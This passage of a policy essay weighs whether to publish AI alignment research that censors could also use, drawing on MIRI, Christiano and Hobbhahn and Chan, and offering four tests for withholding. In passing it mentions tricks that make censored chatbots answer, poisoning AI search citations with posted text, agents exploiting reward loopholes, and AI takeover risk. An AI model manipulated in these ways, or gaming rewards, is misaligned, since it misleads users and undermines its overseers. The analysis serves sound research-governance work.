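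The comparison fits much better for research on finding and removing censorship in chatbots. That work exposes weaknesses in the censor's product, as Wu and colleagues exposed the firewall's exemptions, and the developer can try to fix them. Someone who finds a way to make a Chinese model answer truthfully about Tiananmen could tell the groups that release modified models before telling the public. But the advantage would be small, since the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Early notice would matter more for a trick that works on a company's own chat service, because the company can block the trick overnight and users cannot install an update to make it work again.

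## Proposals to publish some safety research and withhold the rest

Researchers can also use differential publication, which means releasing some kinds of research freely and delaying, limiting or withholding others according to their likely effects. This seems to address the objection about censorship, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons gives a censor almost nothing, while a better way to make a model obey rules might help a censor a lot. But the people who developed the idea mostly worried that AI was progressing too fast, and a rule designed for that concern can give quite different results when the concern is censorship.

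### Technologies that reduce other technologies' risks

The idea grew out of differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his book *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned it into advice for governments, companies and funders. They took climate policy as their model, since low-emission technologies reduce the harm that other technologies do. In the same way, they argued, it may help to delay technologies that increase a risk and bring forward those that reduce it. Their summary, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, names three kinds that reduce risk:

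- Safety technologies modify the risky technology.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying it.
- Substitute technologies offer similar benefits with less risk.

If the risky technology is a censored chatbot, retraining it to answer truthfully is a safety technology. A tool that gets users past the firewall to a foreign chatbot is a defensive technology, and an equally good uncensored open model is a substitute. A training method such as DPO is a safety technology for someone worried about chatbots that explain bomb-making, but it increases the risk for someone worried about censorship. Researchers therefore have to decide which risk matters more before they can use the categories.

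The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), a peer-reviewed version that renames the idea, still concludes that both are sometimes possible. For alignment methods, foresight is easier, because anyone can see that DPO would work for training a model to refuse political questions. Timing is harder to control when DeepSeek and ByteDance devise their own methods. But funders can affect timing without asking anyone to keep a secret. For example, if they pay for better benchmarks for measuring censorship, auditors will have them sooner.

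### What safety researchers worried about

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI safety, stopped publishing most of its results. Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that research would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI feared that understanding how to aim an AI system at a goal might also help others build more powerful systems.

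Soares illustrated the problem with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. It tracks errors but doesn't make computers faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble, and gave this as a reason to delay publication, possibly for a very long time. Secrecy also helped MIRI's researchers think, because they had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share.

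He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and thought others might waste time rediscovering what it already knew. MIRI later turned towards policy and outreach, as a reader's comment on its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes, so it is hard to tell whether the secrecy did more good than harm.

MIRI's main reason for secrecy does not apply well to censorship. How a censor could use a new training method is obvious as soon as someone invents it, and waiting for years would reveal little more. Researchers could still adopt MIRI's change of default, under which they need a reason to publish rather than a reason to withhold. But as a general rule for alignment research, this would hold back a great many papers that are of no use to a censor.

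Paul Christiano led early work on RLHF at OpenAI. Critics said his published research had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he replied that RLHF did not yet add much to profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought someone else would probably have developed it.

A critic commenting on the post credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, partly because it gave developers finer control, "including preventing the AI from saying controversial things". Christiano answered that written examples offer even finer control, although training on them alone works less well. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that it seemed commercially useless and which, by an outsider's guess, Microsoft had trained without RLHF.

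This exchange is directly relevant to censorship, because a censor also wants to keep a chatbot from saying controversial things. The Taiwan experiment supports Christiano, since plain fine-tuning on a few examples was enough. But the experiment started from a finished chatbot, and a government with only a raw pre-trained model might have had the trouble the critic describes.

The two also estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic estimated 8 to 16. If two well-informed people can differ this much about an event that has already happened, estimates of how much a future paper will help a censor are likely to be very rough.

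In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) proposed a more selective policy they called differential publishing. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. The search for a refusal direction is an example. Chan recalled in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that people on Twitter had become worried about H3, a new model design, because it seemed to show that interpretability research was making AI more capable.

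Hobbhahn and Chan thought publication was good unless it advanced capabilities more than alignment. Publishing lets more people build on the work, helps newcomers get noticed and makes researchers check their results more carefully. They suggested choosing the audience according to the risk. The options ranged from a private document for a few trusted people to a specialist forum, a preprint site or a conference. A foundational insight would go to the trusted people first because it could change how everyone builds models. They saw less risk in techniques that only detect something inside a model, and very little in further examples of a known finding.

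In the same discussion, Chan wrote that he knew of no lasting gain in capabilities from interpretability research. He didn't conclude that people should publish everything, since one important case could outweigh many harmless ones. The same is true of censorship. Most alignment papers probably make no difference to a censor, but a few, such as the original RLHF papers, might make a large difference.

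Their sorting rule carries over less well to censorship. It would probably have allowed DPO to be published, because DPO is a simpler way to train a model on preferences and not a discovery about how networks work. But it might keep such a discovery private for years, even if censors had no immediate use for it. Keeping research from censors would also mean changing the trusted circle to exclude people whose employers must censor. That would exclude most of China's AI industry, including the developers whose models' safety matters most to the rest of the world.

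### Public alignment and private capabilities

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum post, argues for nearly the opposite of MIRI's policy. It predicts that governments will take over the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It proposes that they publish their alignment methods in full, including code, training procedures and tests, and keep secret whatever makes their models more powerful.

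In the post's main example, the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers. If the government classifies the method, only American AI becomes safer. If it publishes the method, everyone becomes safer and the United States keeps its lead, because the method doesn't help anyone train a bigger model. The post concedes that RLHF and some other methods improve both safety and capability. For these, it suggests leaving out the details that help capability, or accepting a small loss when that is impossible.

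The post also claims, much less convincingly, that open alignment methods would reduce the risk of AI-enabled authoritarianism. It says dictators have been limited because they needed workers, depended on enforcers who had families and consciences, and could never trust enough people to watch everyone. AI could remove these limits only if it reliably did what the dictator wanted, and alignment methods make AI do what someone wants. Publication could help citizens and parliaments check a government that accepts oversight, but it would do little for people whose government does not.

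The post is more convincing about the drawbacks of secrecy, which apply whatever the reason for it. One is that secrecy reduces outside scrutiny. Outsiders downloaded the compressed version of R1 1776, tested it, and found that it still censored its answers. They can't check whether a company's safety method works in the same way if the company keeps it secret.

Another drawback is duplicated work, since honest safety teams would have to reinvent withheld methods just as censoring companies would. A third is that small companies will probably release their chatbots without the safeguards that others withhold, although a large laboratory can reinvent them.

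Researchers can avoid some of these drawbacks by publishing their evidence and withholding their methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares alignment with medicine, where drug companies keep their manufacturing processes private but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. It proposes a similar record for alignment research, with stricter requirements for claims that will inform deployment decisions than for exploratory work. This would preserve a good deal of scrutiny. But DeepSeek's engineers would also learn from the record which approach had worked, and a method as short as DPO is hard to leave out of a convincing account of its results.

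*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) applies this kind of split to research on manipulating AI search tools by posting text online for them to find and cite. The paper includes measurements of how much the choice of platform and the number of posts matter, which a propagandist could use, but its authors withheld their templates for generating the posts. They published the measurements because companies already sell this kind of manipulation, defenders probably need the numbers more than manipulators do, and nobody could judge how serious the problem is without them.

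### Four tests

Those reasons can be adapted to censorship. Four questions cover most of what matters:

1. Does the work serve any goal equally? A general steerability method works equally well for any target behaviour, so a censor only has to supply the target.
2. Does a cheap substitute exist? If it does, the marginal uplift from publication is small.
3. Who else has it? Withholding achieves little if a Chinese laboratory has already published something equivalent.
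4. Does it help detect censorship? If it does, publication also helps the people whom the censor wants to mislead.

The case for withholding is strong only if the work serves any goal, has no cheap substitute, is in few hands and does nothing to expose censorship. A clear answer the other way on one of these is usually enough reason to publish, because secrecy would then have its usual costs and little benefit. Here are the answers for seven kinds of work:

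| Work | Serves any goal equally? | Cheap substitute? | Who else has it? | Helps detect censorship? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-training algorithm | yes | often, plain fine-tuning | Chinese and Western developers | no | publish (doubtful for a major advance) |
| Harmlessness dataset | no | yes, answers from a chatbot | Peking University and others | slightly | publish |
| Training library | yes | yes, other libraries | ByteDance and others | no | publish (doubtful for small states) |
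| Refusal classifier | only if it accepts any policy | partly, keywords or a prompted model | most large developers | slightly | publish (doubtful if it accepts any policy) |
| Deception detector | no | partly, asking the model itself | few | yes | publish |
| Dangerous-capability test | no | not for a censor's purposes | laboratories and governments | no | publish the method, restrict hazardous questions |
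| Censorship benchmark | no | yes, a censor's own question bank | censors and auditors | yes | publish most of it |

The conclusion about preference-training algorithms is based on existing methods. In the propaganda experiment by Jose and colleagues, the best of these did only slightly better than plain fine-tuning, measured by the share of articles judged to be propaganda. A future algorithm might make slanted answers much more fluent and harder to recognise. Such an algorithm would have no easy substitute, and the main argument for publishing it would be that Chinese developers might soon find it themselves.

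The same conclusion applies to training libraries, mostly because Chinese developers already offer good ones. If those developers stopped offering them, a new Western library could substantially help a small team in a country like Belarus.

Publishing a harmlessness dataset is easier to justify, because it would mostly help a Chinese company pass the nonpolitical parts of the official tests, which most people would welcome. Researchers should still look closely at any political category in the data before releasing it.

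A refusal classifier that recognises only requests for weapons instructions is nearly useless for political censorship, but a Chinese company would value the precision of one that can apply whatever written policy it is given to any text. However, an ordinary language model can already sort text into a censor's categories, as the leaked dataset suggests, so it is unclear how much a specialised classifier would add.

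Deception detectors look for signs that a model's answer conflicts with what the model has learned, so they could expose slanted answers that a reader would not notice. They probably help outsiders more than censors, because a censor can check each answer against the official position, while outsiders often lack such a convenient standard.

The risk of aiding censorship is not a reason to withhold a dangerous-capability test. A good reason to restrict the test's questions is that they may contain information about weapons. Bucknall and colleagues raised the same concern about sharing such tests with rival states.

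A censor could use a censorship benchmark as a checklist, but a foreign list adds little because Chinese companies reportedly prepare up to 70,000 questions of their own. The greater danger is that developers may train their models to pass a published test without fixing the problem it measures. Hobbhahn and Chan describe this danger for tests of deception.

Auditors can keep some test questions secret to detect whether a company has prepared its chatbot for the published ones. Suppose they write 1,000 questions, publish 800 chosen at random and keep 200 secret. If the chatbot answers 90% of the published questions truthfully but only 50% of the secret ones, chance cannot explain the gap, because the margin of error on 200 questions is about seven percentage points.

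None of the seven verdicts is to withhold work on the grounds that it would help a censor, partly because all seven kinds of work are already public. The tests could be much stricter on something new. Researchers who apply the tests to their own papers may be generous, because they need publications for their careers. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes an independent authority, similar to the American standards agency NIST, to decide what counts as an improvement in alignment, and such a body could apply these tests too.

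### Delays, requests, licences and statements

Researchers can also delay publication, share their work with fewer people, or attach conditions to it. Shevlane studied several such attempts for his thesis, using 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. He found some minor successes but slow progress overall, and resistance from both researchers and their institutions. To be effective against censorship, such an arrangement would also have to restrain a state.

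Delaying publication restrains everyone, including states, until somebody leaks or reinvents the work. A general method has no flaw to repair, but auditors could use the delay to learn to recognise its effects. Suppose censors need one month after publication to apply a new method for writing slanted answers, and auditors need four months to build a test that detects those answers. If the auditors get the method three months before publication, their test will be ready when the censors start using the method. People in the censors' country would still receive the slanted answers, but everyone else could find out about them.

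Delay also has the advantage that researchers can reverse it by publishing the method later, whereas they cannot undo publication.

Access on request works better for datasets and models than for ideas. Jose and colleagues offer their propaganda dataset this way. But it is hard to know who is asking, since a student at MESA, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, could send an ordinary academic request. Refusing every Chinese university would also shut out people who work on preventing accidents.

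A developer has more control over a model if outsiders can use it only on the developer's servers. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-3, one of the cases in Shevlane's thesis, after releasing GPT-2 in stages. The company can close the account of a customer it catches misusing the model. But Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude through fraudulent accounts. If that is true, a determined company can get access anyway.

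A licence can forbid the use of code, data or weights for censorship. This might deter a company with a lot of business abroad, such as Alibaba, if someone could prove the breach. Proving it would be hard, because outsiders can rarely tell which method produced a refusal. A government would have little to fear from a licence in its own courts. A licence on code also doesn't cover the idea behind it, so a developer could read the paper and write their own program.

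Impact statements are not binding, but they could at least make researchers consider who else might use their work. Ball and Hackemann cite interviews in which computer scientists agreed that they should think about unintended consequences but rarely did, partly because their field rewards speed.

The forms themselves can make this worse. A standard conference checklist includes a question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse, but does not mention methods. As a result, three alignment papers from 2026 mark the question as not applicable. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* does so because it introduces a training method and releases no risky data or models, and *To Align or Not To Align* does so because it releases only code. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* gives the same answer for a change to a loss function.

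These answers to the form's question are reasonable. But under the guidelines, "not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risks, so a general steerability method can pass without anyone considering how a censor could use it. Conferences could easily improve the form by asking whether the method would work equally well for a goal the researchers reject.

### When a method against catastrophe would also help censors

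Suppose researchers found a way to make a very capable AI agent obey a written rule even when users tried to trick it or a loophole would earn it a higher reward. The method could prevent agents from breaking into other people's computers. It could also make a chatbot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, whatever its users tried. All four tests would favour withholding the method, because it would serve any goal equally, have no easy substitute, be available to few people and do nothing to expose censorship. Yet it might be the research that rival developers most needed.

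*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that current alignment techniques involve a tradeoff. They make AI easier to control, which reduces the danger that it will act against its developers' wishes but makes it more useful to people who want to do harm. A government that greatly increased funding for alignment research would therefore face this tradeoff.

The paper finds a similar difficulty with open weights. Publishing a powerful model makes its safe use harder to ensure. Restricting access to a few groups hinders independent safety researchers and could concentrate power, which the paper treats as a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse. It also argues that social conditions affect the risk of misuse more than the risk of a sudden AI takeover. If so, laws, competition and public pressure can help limit censorship, while people might have few defences against a takeover besides technical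 ones.

In the earlier example with ten developers, whether to publish depends on how many rivals would adopt the safety method and how harmful the additional censorship would be compared with a disaster. If all five rivals adopted the method, the yearly chance of a disaster would fall from 14.0% to 9.6%. Publishing would then be worthwhile unless a year of the additional censorship did more than 4.4% as much harm as the disaster. If only one rival adopted the method, the chance would fall only to 13.2%, and the threshold would be 0.8%.

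These percentages are invented. Someone who expects an AI disaster to kill millions of people would probably publish in both cases. Someone who thinks such a disaster is extremely unlikely would set the threshold much lower and might withhold the method, even if both people agreed on how much it would help a censor.

The inventors could instead share the method privately with the most capable developers, whatever their country. Belarus has no such developer, so it would not receive the method, and the world would lose little safety. But the recipients would have to include companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba, which must also censor, and the method that made their models safer would also help them do so. Outside researchers could not check the method, and one of the recipients might publish it anyway.

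Researchers have more freedom when they choose what to study than when they decide what to publish. Two people whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted made this point about capabilities. Stephen Casper, who later worked on the biology-filtering study with O'Brien, thought that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, considered the choice of research more important than rules about publication. A group that worries about censors could similarly work on detecting deception or testing for dangerous capabilities before it works on making models more obedient. It would probably have to work on obedience eventually, because finding out that an agent is dangerous does not make it safe.
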